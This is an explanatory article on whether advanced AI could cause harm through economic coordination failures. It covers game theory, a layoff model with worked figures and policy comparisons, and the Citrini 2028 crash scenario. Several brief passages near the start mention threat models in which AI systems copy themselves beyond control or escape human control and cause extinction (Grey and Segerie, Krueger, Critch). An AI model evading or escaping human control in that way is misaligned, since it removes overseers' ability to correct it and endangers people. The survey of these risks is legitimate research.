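# Whether advanced AI could cause harm through economic coordination failures

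## The claim and the economic ideas behind it

Economic coordination is how people who mostly never meet fit their plans together on matters such as how much wheat to plant, which factory gets the steel and who pays for a sewer. Modern societies do much of this through markets and prices, and most of the rest through law, politics and public argument. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems able to do most of the mental work people are now paid to do, could change who takes part in these arrangements, how fast they run and whose interests they serve. Some writers think these changes could cause serious harm even if nobody builds a weapon with AI and every system does what its owner wants.

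They contrast this worry with a more familiar one, in which AI does its damage directly. Someone might use it to design a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid, or AI systems might copy themselves beyond anyone's control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts such dangers into misuse, where people set out to do harm, and misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Mass harm by any of these routes can be called "direct catastrophe".

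### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that economic and political breakdown is the main danger has no single source, and writers who use similar language often mean quite different things by it. In the weakest version, coordination failures caused by AI could do serious harm, such as deep recessions, lost savings, mass unemployment and governments unable to act. Such harm can reach hundreds of millions of people, but societies recover from it. In a stronger version, the harm is civilisation-level and societies do not recover, whether because of extinction, a collapse without rebuilding or a permanent loss of human control. Grey and Segerie make a similar distinction. They call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population, and existential only if humanity could never regain its full potential. They class economies destabilised by mass unemployment as a catastrophic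 risk.

The strongest version of the claim is that these failures are the main risk from advanced AI, ahead of direct catastrophe. This does not follow from the other two versions, since someone could believe that a slow economic collapse might end civilisation and still think a pathogen far more likely to do so. Someone could also accept the strongest version while thinking every AI catastrophe improbable, as long as they thought the economic ones were the most likely.

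The most exact argument that economic coordination failures could cause serious harm is a mathematical model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), in which competing firms replace workers with AI past the point that is good for the firms themselves. Workers and owners lose income in the model, but nothing in it leads to the end of civilisation. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, considers a wider range of harms in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*. He lists "widespread failure of societal mechanisms" among his seven top fears, and warns that real social disruption would mean things like violent crime, war and unreliable supplies of food and electricity. He thinks a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals is improbable, though potentially very severe. But he expects several of his fears to come true together and asks readers not to treat them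 as competing, so he does not support the claim that coordination failure is the main risk from AI.

Several authors consider harm to civilisation as a whole. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that many smaller disruptions could weaken societies until one more shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. In this scenario, AI concentrates the world economy in a few companies, elites stop needing workers or soldiers and so stop supporting democratic institutions, and people who cannot compete with machines give up learning skills, until human productivity collapses. Carvalho complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have drawn attention away from this scenario, which does not mean he considers it more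 likely. A forum essay, *AI as a civilizational risk part 3/6*, attributes the danger to fake reviews, fake news and spam, which drown out real knowledge and destroy the trust people need to trade.

In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) says he thinks AI could be more likely than not to cause human extinction. This might happen quickly, through an AI system that escapes control, or gradually, as people lose their influence over society. He does not say which he thinks is more likely.

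In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch estimates a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligences (AI systems that match humans across most tasks) and die out as a result. He gives another 50% to a slower route to extinction, in which people survive that stage but then hand the economy over to machines, industry by industry, until pollution, exhausted resources or war kills them all. Critch confirmed in reply to a reader that the two figures do not overlap, which brings his total to 85%. If a loss of control comes first, the deaths count towards the 35%, even if automated industry causes them. The same reader objected that technology advanced enough for the slow route would probably kill people by a faster one first. Critch's figures are personal forecasts, and he shows no calculation behind them.

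Grey and Segerie list coordination failures among the "risk amplifiers" that make every other risk more likely and more severe, not in their category for systemic risks, which includes mass unemployment and concentrated power. On this view, coordination failure is hardly a separate danger. It matters because it stops people from dealing with other dangers, such as pathogens.

### What prices do

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is the standard account of what a society would lose if its markets stopped working well. It argued that economists had misdescribed the problem an economy has to solve. Finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if one mind knew every resource and every want, but nobody does. The knowledge is scattered among people such as the shipper who knows of a half-empty steamer and the manager who knows which machine is idle. Much of it cannot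 go into statistics, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. Hayek was writing against Oskar Lange, an economist who defended a socialist form of market economy, but his argument has remained relevant beyond that debate.

Hayek's example is tin. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for it, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers respond by using less. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, so the users of those substitutes economise too. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, and hardly any of them know why it is scarce or need to know. Hayek compared prices to a system of telecommunications that lets each producer follow a few pointers, as an engineer watches dials.

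He did not think the adjustments were perfect, and he added that prices do this job less well as they become more rigid. Prices have other limits that matter for AI. They can reflect only the knowledge that people or machines act on when they trade. AI systems might improve this by spotting the half-empty steamer sooner. They might also make it worse if thousands of traders come to rely on copies of a few systems with the same blind spots, because the variety of knowledge behind their bids would shrink even though the number of traders stayed high. Prices also reflect only the wants of those who can pay. A tin market could run smoothly with automated factories as its only customers, so the price system could keep working even if the economy stopped serving people.

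### What agreement does

An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's choice that falls on others and so does not factor into the choice. A factory owner, for example, does not pay for the soot on a neighbour's washing unless a law or a court makes him, so the price of his goods leaves out that cost. Societies deal with large externalities collectively, through votes, courts, regulators and public argument about what is happening and who should bear the cost.

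Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, note that within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change everyone's incentives by setting publicly known rules and liabilities. The usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and competence. No authority can do the same between countries. A new international norm needs a shared definition of the problem, agreement on what is forbidden, technical means of checking compliance and enough political will to punish violators, and AI could weaken any of these.

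Sohl-Dickstein suggests one way it might happen. Many institutions work because people pursue a stand-in for the real goal. American voters want a president who will govern well, while candidates want 270 electoral votes, and the two goals overlap well enough as long as nobody is too good at winning votes. With better tools, candidates find the lies and procedural tricks that win votes and make government worse. He expects AI to make people better at pursuing many such stand-ins at once. The argument rests on an analogy with overfitting, in which a machine-learning system tuned too closely to its training measure gets worse at the task. How far institutions behave like that is an open question. Keep The Future Human, a campaign essay, describes a related weakness in social systems that depend on certain activities staying expensive or laborious.

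Damage to these institutions would cause harm beyond its immediate effects, because societies also use them to repair markets. Sohl-Dickstein similarly asks of any early AI harm whether it would leave people less able to handle later ones.

### Stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas

In everyday use, a coordination failure is an outcome that no one can escape by acting alone, even though everyone involved would prefer another available one. Two different situations fit this description, and game theorists have a standard story for each.

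In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Each cell of the table gives hunter A's payoff, then hunter B's. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunt stag, neither gains by switching. The same is true if both hunt hare, although both would do better hunting stag. Game theorists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium. The hunters stay at the worse one because each doubts that the other will hunt stag. Hunting stag gives A 4 if B turns up and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare gives a certain 3, so A needs to be at least 75% sure of B. If the stag required a hundred hunters, all deciding independently, each would have to be about 99.7% sure of every other hunter. A large group can therefore stay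 at the worse equilibrium even when all its members prefer the better one.

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, gave this idea its standard form in economics, as an explanation of how a whole economy can settle at low output and high unemployment. Let V(eᵢ, e) be one person's payoff from effort eᵢ when everyone else puts in effort e. They separate two properties:

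- There are *spillovers* if other people's effort changes my payoff (V changes with e). These are externalities under another name.
- There is *strategic complementarity* if more effort by others makes more effort by me worthwhile (the extra payoff from raising eᵢ grows with e).

Spillovers alone make an equilibrium inefficient, but multiple equilibria also require strong complementarity. At some level of effort, each person's best effort must rise at least one-for-one with everyone else's. If spillovers are positive throughout, everyone prefers the equilibria with more activity, and an economy at a lower one suffers from a coordination failure in the narrow sense. Cooper and John use a simple example from the economist John Bryant, in which output depends on whoever contributes least. Any common level of effort up to some ceiling is then an equilibrium, because nobody gains by working harder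 than the others.

Complementarity also magnifies shocks. If each person's best effort changes by a fraction ρ of the change in everyone else's, a shock that would by itself cut one person's effort by one unit ends up cutting total effort by 1/(1 − ρ) units, or five units when ρ = 0.8.

The prisoner's dilemma looks similar and behaves differently. Picture two fleets on one fishing ground.

| | B fishes lightly | B fishes heavily |
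|---|---|---|
| **A fishes lightly** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A fishes heavily** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns one more by fishing heavily: 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, or 1 instead of 0 if B fishes heavily. The same is true for B, so both fish heavily and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by holding back. This is the only equilibrium, and it doesn't result from doubt about the other fleet, since A would fish heavily even if B were guaranteed to hold back. In Cooper and John's terms, there is a large spillover (each fleet's heavy fishing reduces the other's earnings by 3) and no complementarity.

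Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the problem in their layoff model "a true externality rather than a coordination failure", using the narrow sense of the latter term. In their model, each firm's layoffs reduce the other firms' sales without changing what is best for those firms to do. In the extreme case, where every task is equally easy to automate, the model becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

### Which remedies can work

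Talk can be enough to produce cooperation in a stag hunt. If A promises to hunt stag and B believes it, B wants to hunt stag too, and A then does best by keeping the promise. A public announcement, a common standard or a credible guarantee can move people from the worse equilibrium to the better one, where they stay without supervision. A bank run has this form because depositors who trust one another to leave their money in have little reason to withdraw it.

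In a prisoner's dilemma, the fleets can agree on every fact and sign a declaration, but each still gains by breaking it. Similarly, the firms in the layoff model foresee the fall in demand but lay off workers anyway. The payoffs have to change. Suppose a regulator charges each fleet 3 for fishing heavily, which is the harm it does to the other. Heavy fishing now brings A 1 instead of 4 if B fishes lightly, and −2 instead of 1 if B fishes heavily, so A does better by fishing lightly whatever B does. An enforceable contract with a penalty would also work, as would a merger, because a single owner of both fleets bears the whole loss.

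Two fleets that meet every year can do better than the table implies, since each can punish the other next season. This works best among a few players who can watch one another, and much less well among thousands of firms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as cases where rival countries agreed to contain the side effects of a technology.

Governments that mistake a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt will hold summits and publish warnings, and everyone will agree without changing their behavior. Governments that mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma will tax or forbid something when a believable guarantee would have solved the problem at almost no cost. Remedies for a prisoner's dilemma also need an authority that can collect the tax or enforce the contract, so they depend on the institutions that make agreements possible, which AI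 might weaken too.

Some of the scenarios in this debate fit neither table. In Carvalho's scenario, the elite gains from dismantling public education and the welfare state and would not willingly give up the result. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of humans to go along willingly with an economy that no longer needs people. When some of those involved prefer the bad outcome, the problem is partly a conflict over power. A guarantee or a well-set tax can resolve it only if the losing side still has enough power to impose one.

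### Harm without a culprit

The most useful general term for dangers of this sort is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *structural risk*, where technology changes people's situation so that even competent, well-meaning people come under pressure to make dangerous choices. Analysts had been dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents, which both direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person abused the system or an engineer let it go wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example of structural risk is the European railways before 1914. On one reading, which historians dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a world war even though the trains ran exactly as designed.

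Their proposed test is to imagine one actor behaving better. If a terrorist gives up his plan, the danger from him is gone. If one firm among hundreds declines to automate, or one fleet among hundreds fishes lightly, the total amount of automation or fishing hardly changes, and the one that held back is poorer. They compare this situation to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

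Structural causes, such as competitive pressure, can also contribute to events that look like accidents. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian whom it had detected in time for an emergency stop. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that jerky driving would make the car look worse than its competitors at a time when the self-driving unit's future was in doubt.

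Cases like this make "structural" an awkward category for sorting risks, since most real disasters mix bad incentives with some incompetence or ill will. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post, concedes that a category for risks where structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries. The category of direct catastrophe has vague boundaries too. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh treated extinction risk as a problem of externalities and global public goods, which markets and governments are likely to neglect. One of his two cases was bioterrorism. A pathogen may cause disaster directly, but the failure to guard against it is a coordination failure.

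### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways a catastrophe could unfold. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and most writing about superintelligence is about this kind. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken the systems that societies rely on "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares this with the way individually trivial greenhouse gas emissions add up to a significant total.

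The mechanism starts with a disturbance, such as a faulty model that many firms use. The disturbance spreads through the links between the economic, political and military systems. Feedback amplifies it, for example when governments respond to unrest with surveillance, which causes more unrest. Past some threshold, the whole system changes state, and a shock it would once have absorbed now makes it collapse. Her worked example is a thought experiment set in 2040, in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. It illustrates how these steps might fit together but isn't evidence that they will.

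The distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" risks differs from the one between direct catastrophe and economic failure. Economic failure can be sudden, as in a bank run, which takes days. Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 includes attacks on power grids by networks of hijacked devices, and pathogens that small laboratories design with AI, so part of the accumulation consists of direct attacks. If a weakened society then fell to an epidemic that a stronger one would have contained, both camps could count the case as support for their view. Estimates of which route is the main risk would then depend on how one divided the blame between the epidemic and the earlier weakening.

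The hypothesis is also hard to test. Kasirzadeh leaves estimating the critical thresholds to other work, and her diagram of the accumulative path allows for partial recoveries within a general decline. Without even a rough threshold, an observer with ten years of bad figures on employment, trust and public order could not tell whether a society was heading for collapse or recovery.

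## Why competing firms could automate more than is good for them

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model layoffs with a few lines of algebra. Nearly all their policy conclusions, and most of the objections to those conclusions, come from one equation.

### The choice each firm faces

In the model, N identical firms sell to the same customers. Each firm has L positions, each covering one task, and at first workers fill all of them at a wage w. AI can do a task for c, so automating a position saves s = w − c before integration costs. Each firm chooses what share α of its positions to automate. It starts with the easiest, and each further one is harder to integrate. When a share α is already automated, integrating the next position costs kα, so the firm's total integration cost is Lkα²/2.

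Layoffs also reduce sales. A displaced worker recovers a fraction η of the old wage w, from a new job or from benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on this sector's goods. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. The N firms split sales evenly, so the firm that laid off the worker loses only ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest.

Compared with a world without automation, firm i's profit per position changes by

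sαᵢ − ℓᾱ − kαᵢ²/2

where ᾱ is the average share automated across all firms. If firm i automates slightly more, it gains s, pays kαᵢ and loses ℓ/N, because its own choice moves the average by only 1/N of the change. It stops where these balance, at (s − ℓ/N)/k. Firms deciding together would count the whole loss and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. The gap between the two shares is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, as long as both lie between 0 and 1.

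The rivals' choices do not appear in the firm's formula, which is why foresight does not help.

The paper illustrates the model with values that are not estimates for any real industry: w = 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, k = 1 and N = 7. With these values, automating a task saves a firm 0.7 and costs the sector 0.35 in sales, of which the firm bears 0.05. Each firm automates 65% of its positions, although 35% would be best for the seven firms together. Profit per position is about 0.061 higher than without AI at 35% automation, but only 0.016 higher at 65%, so competition eliminates about three-quarters of the gain. Workers' average income per position is also lower at 65% automation, at 0.545 compared with 0.755 at 35%.

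Suppose the seven firms agreed on 35% automation and one of them broke the agreement by going to 65%. Its gain would rise from 0.061 to 0.106, while the gain for each of the other firms would fall to 0.046.

### One firm, many firms and no integration costs

A monopolist bears the whole loss of sales and so automates exactly the jointly best share. As the number of firms grows, each one's share of the loss shrinks towards nothing. With the other values unchanged, the formulas give:

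| Number of firms | Share automated | Profit gain per position | Worker income per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 | 0.755 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 | 0.633 |
| 7 | 65% | 0.016 | 0.545 |
| 100 | 69.7% | 0.001 | 0.512 |
| No limit | 70% | 0 | 0.510 |

The gain is zero in the last row because ℓ happens to be half of s. If ℓ were larger, firms in a very crowded market would be poorer than they were before AI.

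Without integration costs (k = 0), a firm that gains by automating one task gains most by automating all of them. This is the case in which the model can become a prisoner's dilemma, but only if the sales lost per task exceed the saving (ℓ > s). The worked example does not meet that condition. Automating a task saves 0.7 and loses 0.35 in sales, so with k = 0 full automation would also be best for the firms jointly. If AI cost 0.8 per task, the saving would be only 0.2. A monopolist would then automate nothing, but seven firms would each automate everything and end up 0.15 per position worse off than if none had.

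So the pure trap needs AI that is only somewhat cheaper than a worker. The pull towards automation "only grows stronger as AI gets cheaper and more capable", as Tsoukalas says in a university press release published by TMCnet as *New BU Research Reveals an "AI Layoff Trap"* (2026). But in the basic model, cheaper AI raises the level of automation firms choose and the joint optimum equally, so the gap stays the same. Once AI is cheap enough for the joint optimum to reach 100%, the gap disappears. Easier integration has the same effect. In the example, full automation becomes jointly best once k falls to 0.35.

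### Which policies change the choice

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare policies by whether they alter the gain from automating one more task. Their formulas give these results for the worked example:

| Policy | Firms automate | Jointly best | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Workers receive half of profits | 63.6% | 35% | 28.6 |
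| Retraining raises η from 0.3 to 0.65 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15 |
| Six of the seven firms agree to hold back | 40% (the six) | 35% | 5 (the six) |
| Automation tax of 0.30 per task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they have lost a job. It adds a constant to spending, so it cancels out when a firm compares two levels of automation. It can even widen the gap, because higher sales attract new firms and raise N. A profit tax of 30% leaves the firm with 70% of every gain and every loss, so the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it. Payments that go only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, work better because they raise η.

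Giving workers shares helps a little, because they spend part of the profits in the sector. Even if workers received nearly all the profits, firms would still automate about 61%. No firm would offer shares to boost its own sales, because for every dollar it gave away, workers would spend 50 cents in the sector, and a seventh of that, about 7 cents, would come back to the firm.

Retraining narrows the gap between the share firms automate and the jointly best share. Firms automate slightly more, because each layoff costs them less in sales, but the jointly best share rises by more, because automation does less damage.

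Bargaining works poorly as a remedy. A firm's own workers can negotiate severance pay, but much of the harm falls on the owners of rival firms, who take no part in those negotiations. If six firms agree to hold back on automation, each gains 0.048 per position, while the seventh gains 0.091, more than the 0.061 it would get by joining. Each firm would therefore prefer to stay out of the agreement while the others join. Rivals also cannot easily observe how much a firm has automated, and they cannot undo its investment by punishing it later.

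The remaining remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for each automated task an amount equal to the loss that task imposes on other firms. That loss is ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.30 in the example. With the tax, each firm chooses to automate 35% of its tasks, but it pays 0.105 per position in tax and gains only 0.061 from automating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that a full rebate would restore the 0.061 gain, but they think it more natural to spend the revenue on displaced workers. In the example, firms would then earn less than the 0.016 they earn without the tax, even if workers spent half the money in the sector. For both firms and workers to be better off in this example, the government would therefore have to return much of the revenue to the firms that automate.

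Recently proposed taxes are far smaller than the corrective tax in the example, which equals the whole cost of the AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists several American proposals. They include a 10% surcharge on what AI companies charge per token (the small unit of text by which they bill), from Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo, and a 3% levy on revenue from model usage, floated by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. In the example, a 10% surcharge would add 0.03 per task and lower automation from 65% to 62%. These levies would also fall on AI that helps workers without replacing them.

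A tax on automation itself would require the government to know which tasks a firm had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and procurement records. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI is harder to tax than physical machines, because it is intangible, mobile and embedded in many different services. A country acting alone might also drive automation abroad, and one suggested response is border charges like those in carbon policy.

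### Wages, entry, better AI and owners' spending

Falling wages are the most obvious way the problem could correct itself. Displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, so wages drop and automation saves less. In a version of the example where the wage falls by half as automation goes from zero to 100%, firms automate about 44% and the joint optimum is about 26%. The gap narrows from 30 percentage points to about 18, but it does not close because each firm still bears only a seventh of the loss. Wages would have to fall close to the cost of AI to eliminate the gap, which would leave workers poor from low pay instead of job loss.

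Free entry and exit do not fix the problem either, because entry changes the number of firms without making any of them bear the full loss. In one case with no integration costs, newcomers stay out because one more firm would lead the whole sector to automate fully, making entry unprofitable. The existing firms therefore keep high profits and automate nothing.

Better AI widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly. If AI produces more per task than a worker does, each firm expects to take customers from its rivals by automating. But when they all automate, market shares stay the same. The joint optimum doesn't change either, so the corrective tax has to be larger. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare leaves out the extra goods people can buy in this case, and that the result does not show that better AI makes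 society worse off overall.

In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spend half of their profits there, just as workers spend half of their wages there, firms automate about 61%. When there are integration costs, the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them closes only if owners spend all their profits in the sector.

### What the model leaves out

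The most serious omission in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's analysis is that it counts firms' lost sales but not buyers' gain from lower prices. In the basic model, an automated task yields as much as a human one, so the sector's output stays fixed. When spending falls by ℓ, customers get the same goods for ℓ less, so they gain as much as firms lose in sales.

Adding the buyers' gain to the firms' profits makes ℓ cancel. The best share to automate is then s/k, or 70% in the example, so firms at 65% would be automating slightly too little. That total still leaves out workers' income. With it included, the net gain from automating the first task is ηw − c, which is what the displaced worker earns afterwards minus the cost of the AI. In the example this is 0.3 − 0.3, or zero, and rising integration costs make automating each further task a loss. This assumes that the 0.3 is pay for useful work,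 not a benefit, and that free time has no value. Firms may therefore still automate far too much, but because displaced workers would have nothing nearly as productive to do. This calculation does not depend on the number of competitors, which is central to the paper's argument.

The lower prices workers pay as buyers don't make up for the income they lose. As automation rises from 35% to 65%, workers' income falls by 28%, while the sector's prices fall by at most about 12%, provided firms at least broke even before AI. The customers who clearly gain are those who earn their living outside the sector.

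The meaning of "sector" is also unclear. Call-centre workers spend almost none of their pay on call centres, so for that industry λ is close to zero and the gap nearly vanishes. The lost spending hurts shops and landlords instead. A λ of 0.5 makes sense only for something close to the whole consumer economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many sectors would show a larger problem, because layoffs in each would reduce sales in all the others. But in a whole economy, the profits and the payments to AI companies also become somebody's income, which the basic model leaves out.

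How much this matters depends on who receives the income from automation and how governments respond. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds that positive effects on demand offset most of the loss to exposed workers, although concentrated share ownership limits how much of the profit from AI is spent on consumption. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), a similar externality causes a slump if policymakers don't respond, but lower interest rates and employment subsidies can turn the slump into a boom.

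The result also depends on η. If displaced workers end up better paid than before, η exceeds 1, each layoff adds to sales and firms automate too little. At η = 1.2, the seven firms would automate about 71% when 80% would be jointly best, and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect η to stay below 1. They cite research showing that laid-off workers suffer large and lasting losses of earnings, and they think AI may learn newly created jobs faster than people can move into them. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because displaced workers' earnings can stay low while new jobs raise other people's incomes, and those people spend too. η also may not be fixed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an extension by Takuma Kimura in which one firm's automation makes it harder for other firms' displaced workers to find jobs, so each firm's best choice starts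 to depend on what the others do.

In the basic model, lost sales do not lead to further layoffs, because a firm's choice does not depend on how much the sector sells. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a structural vulnerability, not a crisis already under way, and say that detecting it would take more displacement than has happened so far. They would look for falling profits alongside mass layoffs. But profits do not fall in their own example, where firms at 65% still earn slightly more than they did before AI.

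### When the firms' choices depend on one another

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) keeps the link between pay and sales but changes the firms' costs. The firms are local service businesses, such as law offices and design studios, that already use AI. Each can keep its full team of specialists working with AI or replace some of them with it. The full team is a fixed cost but earns a higher margin on each sale, while AI fees rise with the number of orders. Keeping the full team is therefore more profitable than automating only when a firm has enough orders.

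Suppose a full team costs 1, AI can replace half of it and workers spend half their pay locally. After AI fees, a firm keeps 80% of each sale with its full team and 60% without it. Sales per firm are 2.6 if every firm keeps its team and 2.35 if every firm automates. These illustrative numbers give the following profits for one firm:

| | Others keep teams | Others automate |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm keeps its team** | 1.08 | 0.88 |
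| **This firm automates** | 1.06 | 0.91 |

As in the stag hunt, each firm does best by copying the others, and all of them prefer the outcome in which they keep their teams. But if firms expect the market to shrink, they will automate, which shrinks it. A temporary transfer from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams can restore the better outcome at no cost to the public. The payments fall to zero once every firm has rebuilt its team. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, by contrast, the tax has to stay for as long as displaced workers earn less than before. Local ownership can also make it more likely that firms get stuck in the worse outcome, because AI fees leave the region regardless of who owns the firms.

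The two stable outcomes may exist together only within a narrow range of AI capability. With these numbers, that range is where AI can replace between about 47% and 52% of the team. Below it every firm keeps its team, and above it every firm automates. The type of trap, and therefore the remedy, depends on cost details that few governments could measure.

### Automation that is too fast

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on lost sales. Displaced workers in their model expect to earn more once they have retrained or changed occupation, but they can't borrow enough against that future income. Money is therefore worth most to them in the early years, when automation cuts their pay. Firms automate too quickly because they value profits over time at the market interest rate and ignore this effect on workers. A tax on automation can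 therefore improve efficiency, even if the government doesn't care about equality.

The remedy is a tax that slows automation. The government would not need it if transfers could fully relieve the borrowing limits. Beraja and Zorzi fit a fuller version of the model to American data, including wages by occupation since 1980. The best tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. With it, half the transition takes 22 years instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. To give displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements, the government would have to pay them about $20,000 each on average.

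The overall gain in welfare is 0.20%. The 2022 working paper version of *Inefficient Automation* put it at 4%. Both figures describe a transition that takes decades, so neither measures what the gain would be if AI displaced a similar number of workers in a few years.

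## Whether lost wages could bring down spending and credit

In the basic layoff model, firms that lose sales don't lay off more workers in response, and nobody has any debts. If further layoffs and debts are added to the model, an initial loss of income could cause further losses. The best-known account of how this might happen is *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research published on 22 February 2026 and which spread online under the title "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Citrini credits the idea to a co-author, Alap Shah, and describes the piece in its preface as "a scenario, not a prediction". It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

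### From layoffs to defaults

In the scenario, the chain begins with business software. AI makes it cheap for companies to write their own programs, so they demand discounts from their software suppliers. Many suppliers also charge per user, so a client that cuts 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. One supplier, ServiceNow, responds by laying off 15% of its own workers and spending the savings on AI. Other companies with many office workers do much the same.

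In the scenario, a typical company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its combined spending on the two falls from $105 million to $90 million. Weak sales do not slow automation, because firms are buying AI to save money.

In Citrini Research's scenario, office workers who lose their jobs take worse ones. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and competition from people like her lowers the pay of existing drivers. Well-paid people account for a large share of spending, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment would reduce discretionary spending, on things like holidays and restaurant meals, by 3–4%, Citrini estimates. People draw on their savings at first, so the damage doesn't show for two or three quarters. Meanwhile, shoppers' AI agents find the lowest prices and avoid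 card fees, which ruins companies that depended on customers not shopping around. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

Losses then reach the lenders. Private credit is lending by investment funds rather than banks, and many of these loans paid for buyouts of software companies. Investors bought Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, for $10.2 billion in 2022, using $5 billion of loans that relied on customers renewing every year. In the scenario, AI replaces the product, Zendesk breaks the terms of its loans, and lenders value the loans at 58 cents on the dollar. Private credit funds lock up their investors' money, which should prevent a run, but several of the largest fund managers own life insurers and have put policyholders' savings into these loans. When regulators in the scenario demand more capital against the loans, the insurers must raise money or sell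 in a falling market, and a crash follows in November 2027.

Mortgages come last in the memo's scenario, and they have not yet failed when it ends. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders assumed that borrowers would keep earning roughly as much as when they signed. By June 2028, house prices have fallen 11% in San Francisco and more borrowers are paying late, though far fewer than in 2008. If mortgages do fail, Citrini Research expects the total fall in share prices to rival the 57% drop of the last financial crisis.

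### How markets reacted

On the Monday after publication, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 800 points. A newsletter by Linas, *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, attributes the fall to the essay and reports that DoorDash fell 6.6%, the fund manager KKR 9% and IBM nearly 13%. DoorDash and KKR are harmed in the scenario, but IBM doesn't appear in it, so something else was probably moving prices too. The economist Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, says only that the essay may have contributed. The Supreme Court had just struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, Trump had imposed new ones, and there was talk of an attack on Iran. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described the dip as possibly the first that a self-published work of fiction helped cause.

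The essay contained no news, so any selling it prompted came from people rethinking what they already knew. Krugman took this as a sign of how nervous investors were. But a calm investor might also have sold a little. An investor whom the essay convinced that a 38% crash was two percentage points more likely would value shares about 0.8% lower. Nor is a recession needed to explain DoorDash's fall. If new competitors make delivery cheap, its shareholders lose what drivers and diners gain. The market reaction is therefore poor evidence about the scenario, though it shows that a well-told story can move prices.

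### Where the money goes

Most of the economists who replied to the essay objected to "ghost GDP", Citrini Research's name for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, points out that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone. If a cluster of chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers, the money goes to whoever owns the output. The owners spend some of it and save the rest, and their savings finance investment. Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, similarly points out that if measured output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too.

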